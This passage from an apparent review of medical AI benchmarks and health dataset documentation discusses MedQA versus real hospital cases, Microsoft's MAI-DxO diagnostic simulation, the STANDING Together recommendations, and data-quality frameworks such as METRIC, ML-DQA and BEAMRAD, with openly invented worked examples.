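| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

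The last column isn't in the paper. It follows from the other three columns if every question had the same number of cases, and it is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

MedQA scores were a poor guide to how the models ranked on the hospital cases. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam and first on the cases, while GPT-4 came second on the exam and sixth on the cases. Across the seven models, the correlation between exam and hospital-case results is about −0.06, which is effectively none, although Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which may be weak evidence about its medical knowledge, but excluding it raises the correlation to only about 0.18.

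Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a correct exam answer does little to predict whether a model will handle similar patients correctly. They compare the fourth column with the third, which doesn't seem quite fair to MedQA, because the third column already includes the cases in the fourth. Comparing the last two columns supports a different conclusion. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of cases that matched questions it had answered correctly, and on only about 9% of the others. Three other models had gaps of more than 25 points. So MedQA seems to have been a fair guide to which topics these models knew but a poor guide to which model was best, which is what a benchmark is mainly for.

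Alaa and colleagues accept that the matching was rough. Two patients can take the same drug for different reasons, and a common diagnosis may be easier on both tests. The models are also old, and newer ones may do much better on the notes. The experiment does show that anyone with hospital data can check a benchmark this way.

Two further results may explain the gap. Exam questions contain little beyond the details needed for the answer, whereas the hospital notes mentioned far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision. The exam also provides a list of possible answers that clinicians don't have when they see a patient, and every model became less accurate as the researchers increased the number of options.

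### The work clinicians want help with

An exam also tests only some of what doctors do. *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) catalogues 450 datasets of medical text, most of them found through literature searches in late 2020. Of these, 205 were usable as benchmarks, and only 18 directly represented something clinicians do. Most of the rest tested narrow technical steps, such as finding the names of diseases in a text.

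The team compared the benchmarks with an earlier survey of which tasks health workers most wanted to automate. Of the 15 most wanted tasks that language software could help with, 11 had no directly relevant benchmark. These included entering patient data, scheduling appointments and developing treatment plans. Processing X-rays and other images had the most benchmarks but ranked last of the 15.

Some benchmarks that did cover clinical work had strange questions. One question about a medical image was "What is not pictured in this image?", which has endless correct answers and no clinical use.

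Medical benchmarks have changed a lot since then. Chen and colleagues sampled 56 benchmarks, 39 of them released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and classed 42 of the 56 as tests of clinical work rather than medical knowledge alone. MedHELM includes administrative tasks, and MedAgentBench puts a model in a simulated hospital record system, so the old complaint that nobody tests paperwork is out of date.

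But a test with a realistic subject can still use unrealistic material. Chen and colleagues judged that only 38% of their sample used highly authentic scenarios. Their "clinical" group also includes HealthBench, whose conversations are mostly artificial, and CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection labeled by software.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Doctors usually have to find out what is wrong by asking questions and ordering tests, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't allow. Microsoft built a benchmark around this process. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters, which work like this:

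1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A language model with the full case file, called the gatekeeper, supplies only the findings requested.
3. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal that the test was a dead end.
4. Once the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

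Nori and colleagues document their benchmark unusually well. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the marking model on five, mostly because it had been too strict. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases for the final test, partly because many of them appeared after the models' training data had been collected.

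Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis and another of whom objects to expensive tests. Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026 and summarised them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026):

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points | 2.3 |
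| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 1.7 |

The system won by a wide margin on both kinds of case, but the margin was larger on the very hard ones. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. If a test mixed the two kinds, with a share *h* of very hard cases, the system would score 80 + 3*h* and the physicians 47 − 11*h*. The system's score would be more than double the physicians' only when *h* is above 0.56. Few doctors work in places where more than half the patients have cases unusual enough for a medical journal.

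Easier cases would narrow the gap further. If nine out of ten patients at a family doctor's surgery had conditions that both the system and the doctor always recognised, and the tenth was like the emergency cases, the system would score 98% and the doctor about 95%. Those proportions are invented, but they illustrate how the gap between the same system and the same doctors can be 47 points or three, depending on which patients the test includes.

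The result also depends on which doctors the system is compared with. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in its article on the study, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), that the physicians could consult reference materials, but the comparison did not include the specialists who would normally treat the hardest cases. It also reports that much of the system's skill came from the underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel added to it.

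The physicians scored 47% on fairly typical emergency cases. It seems more likely that the simulation differs from their usual work than that doctors really miss that many diagnoses. In an emergency department, a doctor can see the patient, ask a colleague, and send someone home safely without a precise diagnosis. The journal cases can't be used to measure how often a system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, because every patient in them has something wrong.

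A separate study of emergency patients, also in *Science*, found a smaller gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model, o1, is older than the best ones Microsoft tested, and it received the patient's history instead of having to ask for it. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why one gap is 12 points and the other 33, but the AI outperformed physicians in both.

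### Evidence beyond documentation

A fully documented test can still measure the wrong thing. MedQA's curators could list the specialties, state the limitations and describe the risk of contamination, filling every gap that Chen and colleagues found. The benchmark would then score higher on MedCheck, but Llama 3 would still rank sixth on the exam and first on the hospital notes. A description such as "multiple-choice questions from licensing exams" would give a careful reader fairly good reason to suspect this problem, but only a comparison with real cases could confirm it.

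Researchers can easily test what a benchmark measures by removing the answer options, adding irrelevant details, or rewording a question without changing its meaning. A model with sound medical knowledge should give much the same answers. If a model's score falls sharply, the original test was partly measuring something else. Researchers can also delete the description of the patient and leave only the options. A model that still does well must be relying on clues in the wording or on memorized test material.

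Checking whether a benchmark ranks models correctly requires hospital data. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test models on both public benchmarks and their own cases, then publish only how closely the two sets of results agree, so no patient records leave the hospital. The published results would form a leaderboard of benchmarks. Agreement at one hospital might not hold at another, for the same reasons that models need local validation, so several hospitals would need to use the same method.

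Even an accurate model may not help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study of about 1,300 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using any sources they chose. Neither standard medical exams nor simulated patients predicted this failure. The models have improved since, but a benchmark without human users can't show whether the problem remains.

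The remaining step is to measure what happens to patients. Microsoft's simulation did not show how patients would fare, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, and the company plans a hospital study. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) quotes a hospital executive who thinks the model in the other *Science* study may be ready for use, but who says it is an open question how to introduce such a tool so that it improves care.

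Clinical trials are too slow to replace benchmarks, because developers may release several new models before a trial ends, but researchers could use them to check benchmarks. If a trial compared patients' outcomes across four or five models, researchers could see which benchmark had ranked those models correctly, and would have some reason to trust its rankings of newer models.

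## STANDING Together: a standard agreed by vote

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2025, presents recommendations that went through four rounds of voting, whereas a single research team chose MedCheck's 46 criteria. The recommendations come from STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability), a programme led from Birmingham, England. It began in 2021 with funding to address racial and ethnic bias, but the team widened its scope because many other attributes, such as age, disability and poverty, also affect health and can compound each other.

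The 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for curators and 11 for users, are probably the closest thing the field has to an agreed standard for documenting health datasets. Heinke and colleagues counted 51 items because they split the recommendations into single pieces of information.

### How the vote worked

The team used the Delphi method, in which organisers put proposals to a group several times and revise them between rounds in response to comments. It went like this:

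1. The team drafted 30 items from a survey of experts and a literature review, published by Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023) as *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*. The review covered academic work since 2015 but not government reports.
2. In autumn 2022, 194 people voted online on every item, on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". The team revised the items, and 106 people voted in a second round.
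3. The team then held a four-week public consultation, which produced one more item. In spring 2023, 71 people voted on it.
4. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham for two days. They discussed each item, edited its wording on a shared screen and voted again. They removed three items and added one, which left 29.

The team also interviewed 28 experts and recruited an advisory group of 34 people from 14 countries to bring in views from poorer countries.

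The voting threshold made it very hard to remove an item online. At least 75% of voters had to choose "probably exclude" or "definitely exclude", so 145 of the 194 people in the first round could have opposed an item without removing it. No item reached that threshold. Because it was so high, surviving the online rounds is very weak evidence that voters supported an item. At the meeting, an item needed at least 70% of the votes to stay in, or 19 of 26 if everyone voted, and three abstentions were enough to void the vote and reopen the discussion. The 26 people at the meeting made all three removals, and seven of them belonged to the groups that had overseen the project.

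A process like this can show that people in many jobs consider the items relevant and understand the wording. On average, about 31% of online voters were computer or data scientists, 21% were health professionals and 16% were members of the public. The process can also catch omissions, as the public consultation did, and it may give regulators and editors more confidence in the result than in one team's list.

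The vote cannot show that following the recommendations makes models fairer or comparisons more reliable. That would take an experiment, such as giving some teams a documented dataset and others the same data without the documentation, then testing their models. The vote also doesn't show which items matter most, so someone with time to check only five of the 18 items for curators has no guidance on which to choose.

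The result also depends on who voted. The team recruited through invitations, social media and referrals, and people who volunteer to vote on a transparency standard probably favour transparency. If sceptics were more likely to drop out between rounds, agreement would have seemed to grow. The team acknowledges that tired respondents may have accepted most items without thinking critically.

The voters in the four rounds came from 25 countries. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) describes the voting as involving more than 350 people from 58 countries, but those figures cover everyone who contributed in any way, and the count of countries includes people who only read a draft on the project's website.

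### The 18 items for curators

| Group | Items | What the curator should describe |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and origin | 6 | A summary in plain language; the version and terms of access; why the dataset exists and who paid for it; where the data arose and what patients were told; how the curator sampled or combined records; changes over time in patients, medical practice or equipment |
| People in the data | 3 | Which groups are present or missing; who recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and how; which groups risk worse health for social reasons |
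| Sources of bias | 6 | General limitations; any altered or synthetic data; missing data; bias from devices or processing; people whom the collection process left out; bias in the labels |
| Ethics and participation | 3 | Privacy law, permissions and communities' rights over their data; the role of patients and the public; any earlier assessments of bias or social impact |

Many of these items come from Healthsheet, whose first author was in the STANDING Together working group. The new list covers in more detail how faults can affect some patients more than others. Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Even if a hospital database has an oxygen reading for every patient, the readings are less accurate for some of them. Users are unlikely to suspect this unless the curator names the device and mentions the problem.

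The item on labels covers a similar risk. One algorithm for allocating health care used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because the health system had spent too little on Black patients, the algorithm systematically underestimated their illness. The cost figures could all have been correct, so an audit for data-entry errors alone would have missed the problem.

Some items would have applied to datasets that later caused trouble. To follow them, the publisher of the Kaggle stroke table would have had to state where the data came from and whether the patients were synthetic. The curators of the Pima diabetes data would have had to describe how they respected the community's rights over its data.

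None of the 18 items covers how to split the data, which task to set or which metric to use. A curator could follow all of them and still release a database with no shared task, like MIMIC-III. The STANDING Together team concentrated on bias and recommends using Healthsheet or the original datasheet as well.

### The 11 items for users

Laws and Cockburn illustrate the recommendations with a tool that would detect when a pregnant woman's condition is getting worse. Suppose a hospital group builds one from its own records. Under the first item for users, the group should provide documentation for every dataset it uses, in line with the 18 items for curators.

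The next six items concern groups of patients. Before testing the model, the developers name the groups for whom it might work badly, such as women who don't speak the hospital's main language. The recommendations call these "contextualised groups of interest", people who share an attribute linked to worse outcomes in the setting where the model will be used. The developers check that the data include these groups and report whether the model uses attributes such as ethnicity, directly or through a proxy. They report its performance for each group, with a measure of uncertainty, and look for performance gaps in groups they had not thought of.

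They also disclose any attempt to even out performance between groups, for example by setting a lower alarm threshold for one group. STANDING Together does not endorse such methods, because researchers are still debating their validity.

Three items cover the fit between the data and the tool. Developers report the data's limitations, any difference between the dataset's purpose and the tool's, and the findings of earlier assessments. Under the last item, they state the clinical risks they have found and plan how to monitor and reduce them. The law already requires some of this for commercial medical devices.

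### Why curators and users have separate lists

The team separated the lists because it concluded that bias in data can be judged only against a defined use. The lack of adults in a collection of children's chest X-rays is not a fault if the aim is to detect pneumonia in children. But Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues (2024) found in *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* that, during the pandemic, some curators put old X-rays of children into COVID-19 datasets without acknowledging it. If those children were the healthy comparison group for adults with COVID-19, a model could score well by recognising small ribcages. The original curator couldn't have foreseen this, and later users would have struggled to spot it unless they were told the patients' ages.

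So curators describe what they know about the data, and users judge whether the data fit their purpose. The two roles aren't fully separate, because curators have to decide which attributes are relevant to health before they know how the data will be used. A curator in India might record caste, while one in France would not think of it. For this reason, the recommendations deliberately include no fixed list of attributes.

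Radiologists instead recommend that imaging datasets report age, sex, race and ethnicity as standard practice, within the limits of patient privacy, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*. A short fixed list is easier to check and makes datasets easier to compare, but it can miss the attributes that matter most locally.

### A worked example: "unknown" ethnicity

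Suppose a curator in a city hospital releases 1,000 records, and 200 of them list the patient's ethnicity as "unknown". Under one item, the curator reports this share and explains it if possible. In this hospital, receptionists ask about ethnicity at booked appointments, but often nobody asks patients who arrive by ambulance. Under the item on missing data, the curator adds that ethnicity is unknown for 120 of the 200 emergency patients (60%) and 80 of the 800 others (10%).

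A user then tests a diagnostic model on the records:

| Recorded ethnicity | Patients | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| Black | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| Unknown | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 858 | 86% |

The recommendations tell users to check whether the data's limitations differ for people whose attributes are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and to report differences that could affect performance. A user who does this finds that the model is wrong for three in ten of the 200 patients. Many researchers would instead drop these patients because they can't assign them to a group. The overall accuracy would then rise to 90%, and the model would seem to work about equally well for everyone.

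The curator's explanation suggests a cause, since emergency patients may be harder to diagnose, but ethnicity could also play a part. The model's recorded accuracy for Black patients is 88%, but if 60 of the 200 patients in the "unknown" group are also Black, its accuracy for all 160 Black patients could be anywhere from 55% to 93%. The true figure depends on how many of the model's 60 mistakes in the "unknown" group were on Black patients.

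Documentation cannot narrow that range, but with it the user knows to compare emergency patients with the rest, report the result as a risk, and ask the hospital to start recording ethnicity in its emergency department.

### Prompts for inquiry or a checklist

The STANDING Together team hopes for "culture change rather than checklists" and wants curators and users to write a reflective statement on each item instead of ticking yes or no. It holds that every dataset has limitations, that describing them makes a dataset more valuable, and that failing to describe them is itself a limitation.

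This is quite different from choosing benchmarks by how complete their documentation is. Suppose the curator in the example had deleted the 200 patients of unknown ethnicity and said so in a sentence. Every remaining record would have an ethnicity, and every question on the datasheet would have an answer. Someone counting answers would rate this version as highly as the original, or higher if the original curator had admitted to not knowing why the values were missing. But a person who read the answers would prefer the original, because it still includes the patients for whom the model fails.

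The team is unclear about what it means when a curator cannot meet a recommendation. It says that people should not see this as a deficiency of the dataset, but it also wants the curator to flag the omission as a source of uncertainty that could contribute to harm. Both make sense if the aim is to encourage honesty, since curators will not admit to gaps if they expect to be punished for them. But for someone choosing a benchmark, a gap is a deficiency whenever the planned comparison depends on the missing fact, even if the curator openly admits it.

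The recommendations also don't help researchers rank datasets. They include no score, threshold or template, and the team leaves the format of the documentation to curators and journals. Two datasets could both follow the recommendations with documentation that looks completely different. A researcher choosing between them would have to read both documents closely, which is slow but may be the right way to choose a benchmark.

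The items will probably also stop being prompts for reflection if organisations start to require them. An editor with 40 manuscripts has little time to assess 29 reflective statements, and checking whether each one exists is much quicker. The first item for users mentions auditing datasets against the recommendations, which would be difficult without deciding whether each recommendation is met.

### How existing datasets fare

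The team tested the usefulness of its draft by reviewing datasets in three areas of medicine. These reviews mostly count how many datasets report a given attribute, so they measure documentation completeness, whatever the team thinks of checklists:

| Area | Datasets | Report sex or gender | Report race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 192 | Under 25% | Under 25% |
| Mammography | 254 | 30% | 13% |
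| Heart failure | 72 | 85% | 29% |

Alderman and colleagues found that only 48% of the COVID-19 datasets documented the country the patients came from and 43% reported age. The datasets also often lacked information on labelling, ethical review and consent, and many reused older data in ways that were hard to trace.

The mammography figures include the correction in *Corrigendum to "Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets"*, which added one dataset to several of the counts. The low figure for sex or gender may be less worrying than it looks, because nearly all mammography patients are women and curators may have thought it obvious. Only one dataset made clear whether "female" referred to sex or gender. Access is a bigger problem for benchmarking. Of the 254 datasets, 190 were private and another 36 had barriers that prevented access, so other researchers could use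 28.

Heart-failure datasets were much better at reporting age and sex. Laws, Charalambides and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity and inclusion within datasets in heart failure*, found that 86% reported age, but only 11% reported socioeconomic status. In the 21 datasets that reported race or ethnicity, 89% of people were categorized as "White" or "Caucasian". It is impossible to tell whether the other 51 datasets were more or less diverse.

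These results are a baseline and can't show whether the recommendations work, because most of the datasets are older than the recommendations. The heart-failure search, for example, ended in August 2022. To test the recommendations, someone would have to repeat the reviews on datasets released after them. Even then, an improvement might have another cause, because reporting can vary a lot from year to year without any new standard. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* reviewed 268 eye studies and found that the share reporting race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023.

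### Recording patients' sex without testing by sex

A study that made the news in September 2026 looked at what users do with demographic data once they have it. Walston and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies that tested radiology products already on sale. They set aside 92 studies of breast, prostate and other sex-specific imaging, which left 453 in which researchers could have compared results for men and women:

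- 366 studies (81%) recorded the patients' sex.
- 59 studies (13%) reported how well the product worked for each sex.

So in about five out of six studies that recorded sex, the researchers published no comparison by sex. Only 14% of all studies reported the number of patients in different age groups. Even if curators followed all 18 of their recommendations, this gap would remain, which is a good argument for a separate list for users.

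Asking researchers to report more would only partly solve the problem, because many test sets are too small. Walston's team applied Wilson's confidence interval, the method used above for a group of five patients, to studies of tuberculosis detection. They found that 67% of the datasets were at risk of being too small for an analysis by sex, according to AlphaGalileo's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*. Men and women each make up about half of most populations, so this risk must be higher for smaller groups.

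AlphaGalileo also reports that publishing results by subgroup has not become more common, but the study's own figures are less definite. The odds that a study reported such results rose by about 4% per year of publication, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. The odds of describing the patients' demographics rose by about 6.5% a year, which was statistically significant. Researchers seem to be slowly getting better at describing their patients, but it's unclear whether they are also getting better at testing their models on different groups.

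In Osaka Metropolitan University's announcement, Walston called the problem systemic and said everyone from researchers to regulators needed to act. Regulators' public files have similar gaps. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites evidence that only 3.6% of US regulatory files on AI devices include patients' race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% include any information on their socioeconomic status.

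### Acknowledged more than required

STANDING Together released a first version of its recommendations, *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The journal paper followed more than a year later. The team left regulators, funders and journals to decide whether to make the recommendations compulsory.

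Regulators, funders and editors have so far mostly just acknowledged the STANDING Together recommendations. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, included the programme in its plan for regulating medical software, as a tool for identifying bias. Laws and Cockburn report that the Australian regulator and one funder, the UK's Medical Research Council, have also acknowledged the recommendations. In February 2025, the European Association of Science Editors summarised the paper *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* on its website and told editors that the recommendations would be useful when they handle manuscripts.

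None of this makes the recommendations mandatory. In December 2025, Laws and Cockburn still described them as best-practice guidance and wrote that adoption needed more work. They also noted a lack of supporting tools, such as documentation standards and operating guidance. Laws is one of the paper's lead authors and has no obvious reason to play down its success. Some of the acknowledgement also comes from organisations that took part, since the paper's authors include two MHRA employees and a staff member at the journal that published it.

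Laws and Cockburn name no data repository among the adopters, although repositories that check submissions, as PhysioNet does, are well placed to apply the recommendations. They can question the curator before release, while the curator still remembers the answers, whereas a journal usually sees a dataset only after someone has built a model on it.

### The cost to poorer institutions

Documentation takes staff time, and the places with the fewest staff are often those whose patients are missing from existing datasets. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 collections of MRI scans, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country. A clinic in Malawi with one part-time data manager could not document its data as fully as the large AI-READI team did. If researchers chose benchmarks by how complete their documentation was, the clinic's patients would still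 be left out.

The STANDING Together team responds that curators who can't meet a recommendation should say so and explain why. Laws and Cockburn add that the recommendations are not meant to be fully implemented in every setting. This helps the clinic, which could write "we did not record income because we had no staff to ask" in a few seconds. The team also says funders should pay for the work. That is reasonable, but funders would have to agree, and richer institutions are better at winning grants.

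Like the datasets, the process did not represent everyone. The team admits that working in English and mostly online will have excluded some people, and that 58 countries is well short of the UN's 193 members. The recommendations were available only in English at publication.

### The risk of recording sensitive attributes

Testing whether a model works for a minority group requires recording who belongs to it. In some countries, a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. Even in safer countries, a combination of rare attributes may identify a patient after the curator has removed their name, especially if someone can link several datasets.

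The team puts avoiding harm to patients first. It says curators should assess the risk that someone could identify a patient, document what they did about it, and publish summary figures instead of individual records where the risk is too high. For example, a curator could state that 3% of patients are refugees without marking which ones.

This protects the refugees but makes it impossible for a user to test a model on them, because the user doesn't know which predictions to compare. Following a recommendation for curators therefore makes it harder to follow one for users. The public release of the AI-READI diabetes data already has this problem.

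The curator could get around this by keeping the sensitive column private, running other people's models on the full data, and publishing only the accuracy for each group. This would be more work for the curator, and results for very small groups could still expose someone's private information. It would also suit a rich hospital better than the clinic in Malawi, which would need computers and staff to run the models.

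## Scoring quality directly: METRIC, imaging checklists and the European label

STANDING Together's recommendations cover what curators and users should write about a dataset. Someone who has the files can also examine the data directly by counting missing values, comparing labels from different doctors or checking how many patients are children. Many researchers instead take a model's high score as evidence of good data. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) object in *Metric Hub* that the score also reflects the choice of model and how well it was trained. Adding rare cases to a test set can also lower every model's score while making the test more useful.

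### What METRIC covers

Becker's group, centred on Germany's national metrology institute, built on a list of quality characteristics that some of its members had published earlier. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, drew up the list in three steps:

1. They searched three databases and the reference lists of relevant papers, which gave 5,408 studies, and kept 120.
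2. They collected every term these studies used for an aspect of data quality. There were 461, often with conflicting definitions or none.
3. They grouped the terms by meaning into five clusters, which contain 15 dimensions and 23 subdimensions.

| Cluster | What it covers | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Errors by devices and people, missing values, credibility of the source | A first-year student made the diagnosis, not a trained physician |
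| Timeliness | Whether the data are recent enough | Cholesterol readings from 20 years ago, used to predict heart risk today |
| Representativeness | Variety of patients and devices, amount of data, balance between classes | No patients under 30, for a model meant for all ages |
| Informativeness | Clarity, repetition, and how much each column or gap reveals | A doctor's comment too ambiguous to turn into a label |
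| Consistency | Format, logic, and stable patterns across groups and over time | A scan report describes the left kidney of a patient who had already donated it |

METRIC is meant for assessing a dataset for a specific use. Schwabe and colleagues say it isn't for rating a dataset "in vacuum". For some dimensions, such as measurement noise, whether more or less is better depends on the use. A model trained on very clean heart recordings may do badly in a clinic where patients move during the test, and adding noise to the training data can sometimes improve the model.

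Schwabe and colleagues put documentation in a separate cluster with security, privacy and the FAIR principles. They treat that cluster as a prerequisite and say that good documentation greatly helps in assessing the content, although the assessment does not depend on it. Documentation and content still overlap, because METRIC's subdimensions include traceability, which covers whether anyone documented changes to the raw data, and the expertise of the people who took the measurements. A reader could not determine either by analysing the columns of the Kaggle stroke table.

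### From dimensions to measurements

METRIC originally came without a way to measure its dimensions. Becker and colleagues added 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions they consider mostly quantitative. (They count 26 dimensions in METRIC, not 15, presumably because they include some subdimensions.) Each metric has a card with its formula, range of possible values, the data it suits and its known pitfalls. A decision tree for each dimension helps users choose among metrics.

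The tree for accuracy, for example, starts with whether a ground truth exists, such as repeated measurements of the same patient or a gold-standard test. If so, the user can measure how closely the values agree. If none exists, as is common in medicine, the tree leads to weaker substitutes such as entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the values are. According to the card for entropy, the measure's meaning depends on context, because high entropy can indicate noise or real biological diversity.

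The 14 dimensions include completeness, noisy labels, uniqueness and dataset size, but not expertise, traceability, plausibility or deliberate falsification. The library would therefore have detected the duplicate records in the two Kaggle tables, but it does not measure the more serious problem, the tables' missing provenance.

Becker and colleagues demonstrated the library on PTB-XL, a public collection of heart recordings. They computed metrics for the original data and for versions in which they had changed the balance of the sexes, the recording devices or the diagnoses. This can show whether a metric responds to a known fault, but not what value is good enough. The team only advises users to record their thresholds "if available".

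### Completeness and duplicates in a small table

Here is an invented extract from an intensive-care dataset. A dash means that nobody recorded a value.

| Row | Patient | Age | Heart rate | Lactate | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | 71 | 110 | 4.1 | Yes |
| 2 | P2 | 54 | 82 | – | No |
| 3 | P3 | 63 | 95 | – | No |
| 4 | P4 | 80 | 121 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 5 | P4 | 80 | 121 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 6 | P5 | 47 | – | – | No |

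Each of the six rows should have four values, not counting the patient number, for a total of 24. Four are missing, so data completeness is 20/24, or 83%. The duplicate rate is the share of rows that repeat an earlier one, here 1/6, or 17%.

Now suppose the curator tries to improve these figures:

| Version | Completeness | Duplicate rate | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 83% | 17% | P4 counts twice |
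| Copy removed | 80% | 0% | Four values are still missing |
| Copy and all incomplete rows removed | 100% | 0% | Only P1 and P4 are left, and both died |
| Copy removed, gaps filled with column averages | 100% | 0% | Every survivor has a lactate of 4.55, like the patients who died |

Removing the copied row is clearly right, but it lowers completeness because that row had no gaps. The two versions with perfect scores are the worst, and a user who saw only the two percentages would pick one of them. METRIC has a separate dimension for gaps that carry information, as the missing lactate values do here, so a user who checked all the dimensions would be more likely to notice the problem.

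Even the counting depends on knowledge from outside the table. Without the patient numbers, rows 4 and 5 could describe two people who happened to have the same four values, though that would be very unlikely in a table with 50 columns.

### Checking data inside a hospital

The idea that data quality depends on use is older than medical machine learning. Schwabe and colleagues trace it to a 1996 paper by Wang and Strong, who divided data quality into dimensions from the data user's point of view. Later frameworks for health records often considered one patient at a time and neglected whether the patients represented a population. That makes sense for a doctor, who needs a chart to be right about one person. Recent work such as *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* still defines quality by intended use.

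Sendak, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of ML-DQA*, turned fitness for purpose into a procedure. They work mostly at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, and adapted a framework that large American research networks had already agreed on for reusing health records. Clinicians first choose which pieces of information a planned model needs, and staff extract them from the records. The checks then have three phases:

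1. *Preparation.* Clinicians and data scientists group entries that mean the same thing and convert units. Duke's records had 38 different ways of capturing blood glucose.
2. *Checks and reports.* The team tests whether values are present (completeness), have the expected type and range (conformance) and make clinical sense (plausibility), both overall and over time. One plausibility check is whether older patients die more often, as they should.
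3. *Adjudication.* A clinician reads the reports and decides whether each piece of information is fit for use. The team tries to repair whatever fails, and leaves it out of the model if the repair doesn't work.

The preparation rules show how much local knowledge this takes. The team assumes that any weight above 1,200 is in ounces and converts it to pounds. That rule would miss a 60-pound child whose weight was recorded in ounces, as 960, so a later check has to catch the error. Another rule assigns the birth date 31 December 1841 to patients who have none recorded. An outsider who calculated the completeness of such a table would find no missing birth dates, although some patients would appear to be about 180 years old.

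A plausibility check would probably also have flagged the Kaggle diabetes table, in which two measures of blood sugar were only weakly related. A careful forger could still pass the check by building the expected relationships into an invented table.

Sendak and colleagues applied the procedure to five projects with 247,536 patients, including models for sepsis in children and complications after lung transplants. They ran 2,999 checks. On average, a project needed about six people, who changed or dropped 23 pieces of information. This shows that hospitals can run the checks and that the checks find problems. The study did not compare models built with and without the checks, so it does not show how much the models improved.

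The result also applies only to the use that was reviewed. A clinician at Duke who accepts the lactate values for a sepsis model has not approved them for a study of kidney disease. The procedure also produces no overall grade that someone choosing a public benchmark could look up.

### Checklists that grade the documentation

Checking data this way requires access to the records and several people's time. Grading the documentation is easier, because an assessor needs only what the curator has published. In *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*, Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) developed BEAMRAD, a 45-item tool for doing this. They applied it to 37 public datasets released between 2019 and mid-2023: 15 of MRI scans, five of photographs of the retina and 17 of electrical recordings of the heart (ECGs).

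| Information | Share of datasets that provided it |
|---|---|
| Why the creators made the dataset | 95% |
| Where they collected the data | 92% |
| Which devices they used | 86% |
| How people labelled the data | 58% |
| When they collected the data | 46% |
| Instructions given to the labellers | 26% |
| Known limitations | 19% |
| Missing data | 14% |
| Size of the main sources of error | 11% |

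Each percentage excludes datasets to which the item doesn't apply, such as ECG collections without labels. Curators mostly described the dataset's purpose and equipment, and seldom its faults. Some of the published figures are unreliable. Galanty and colleagues report that 26 of the 37 datasets gave their criteria for including patients, but their percentages for the three types of data work out to only about 18 datasets in total.

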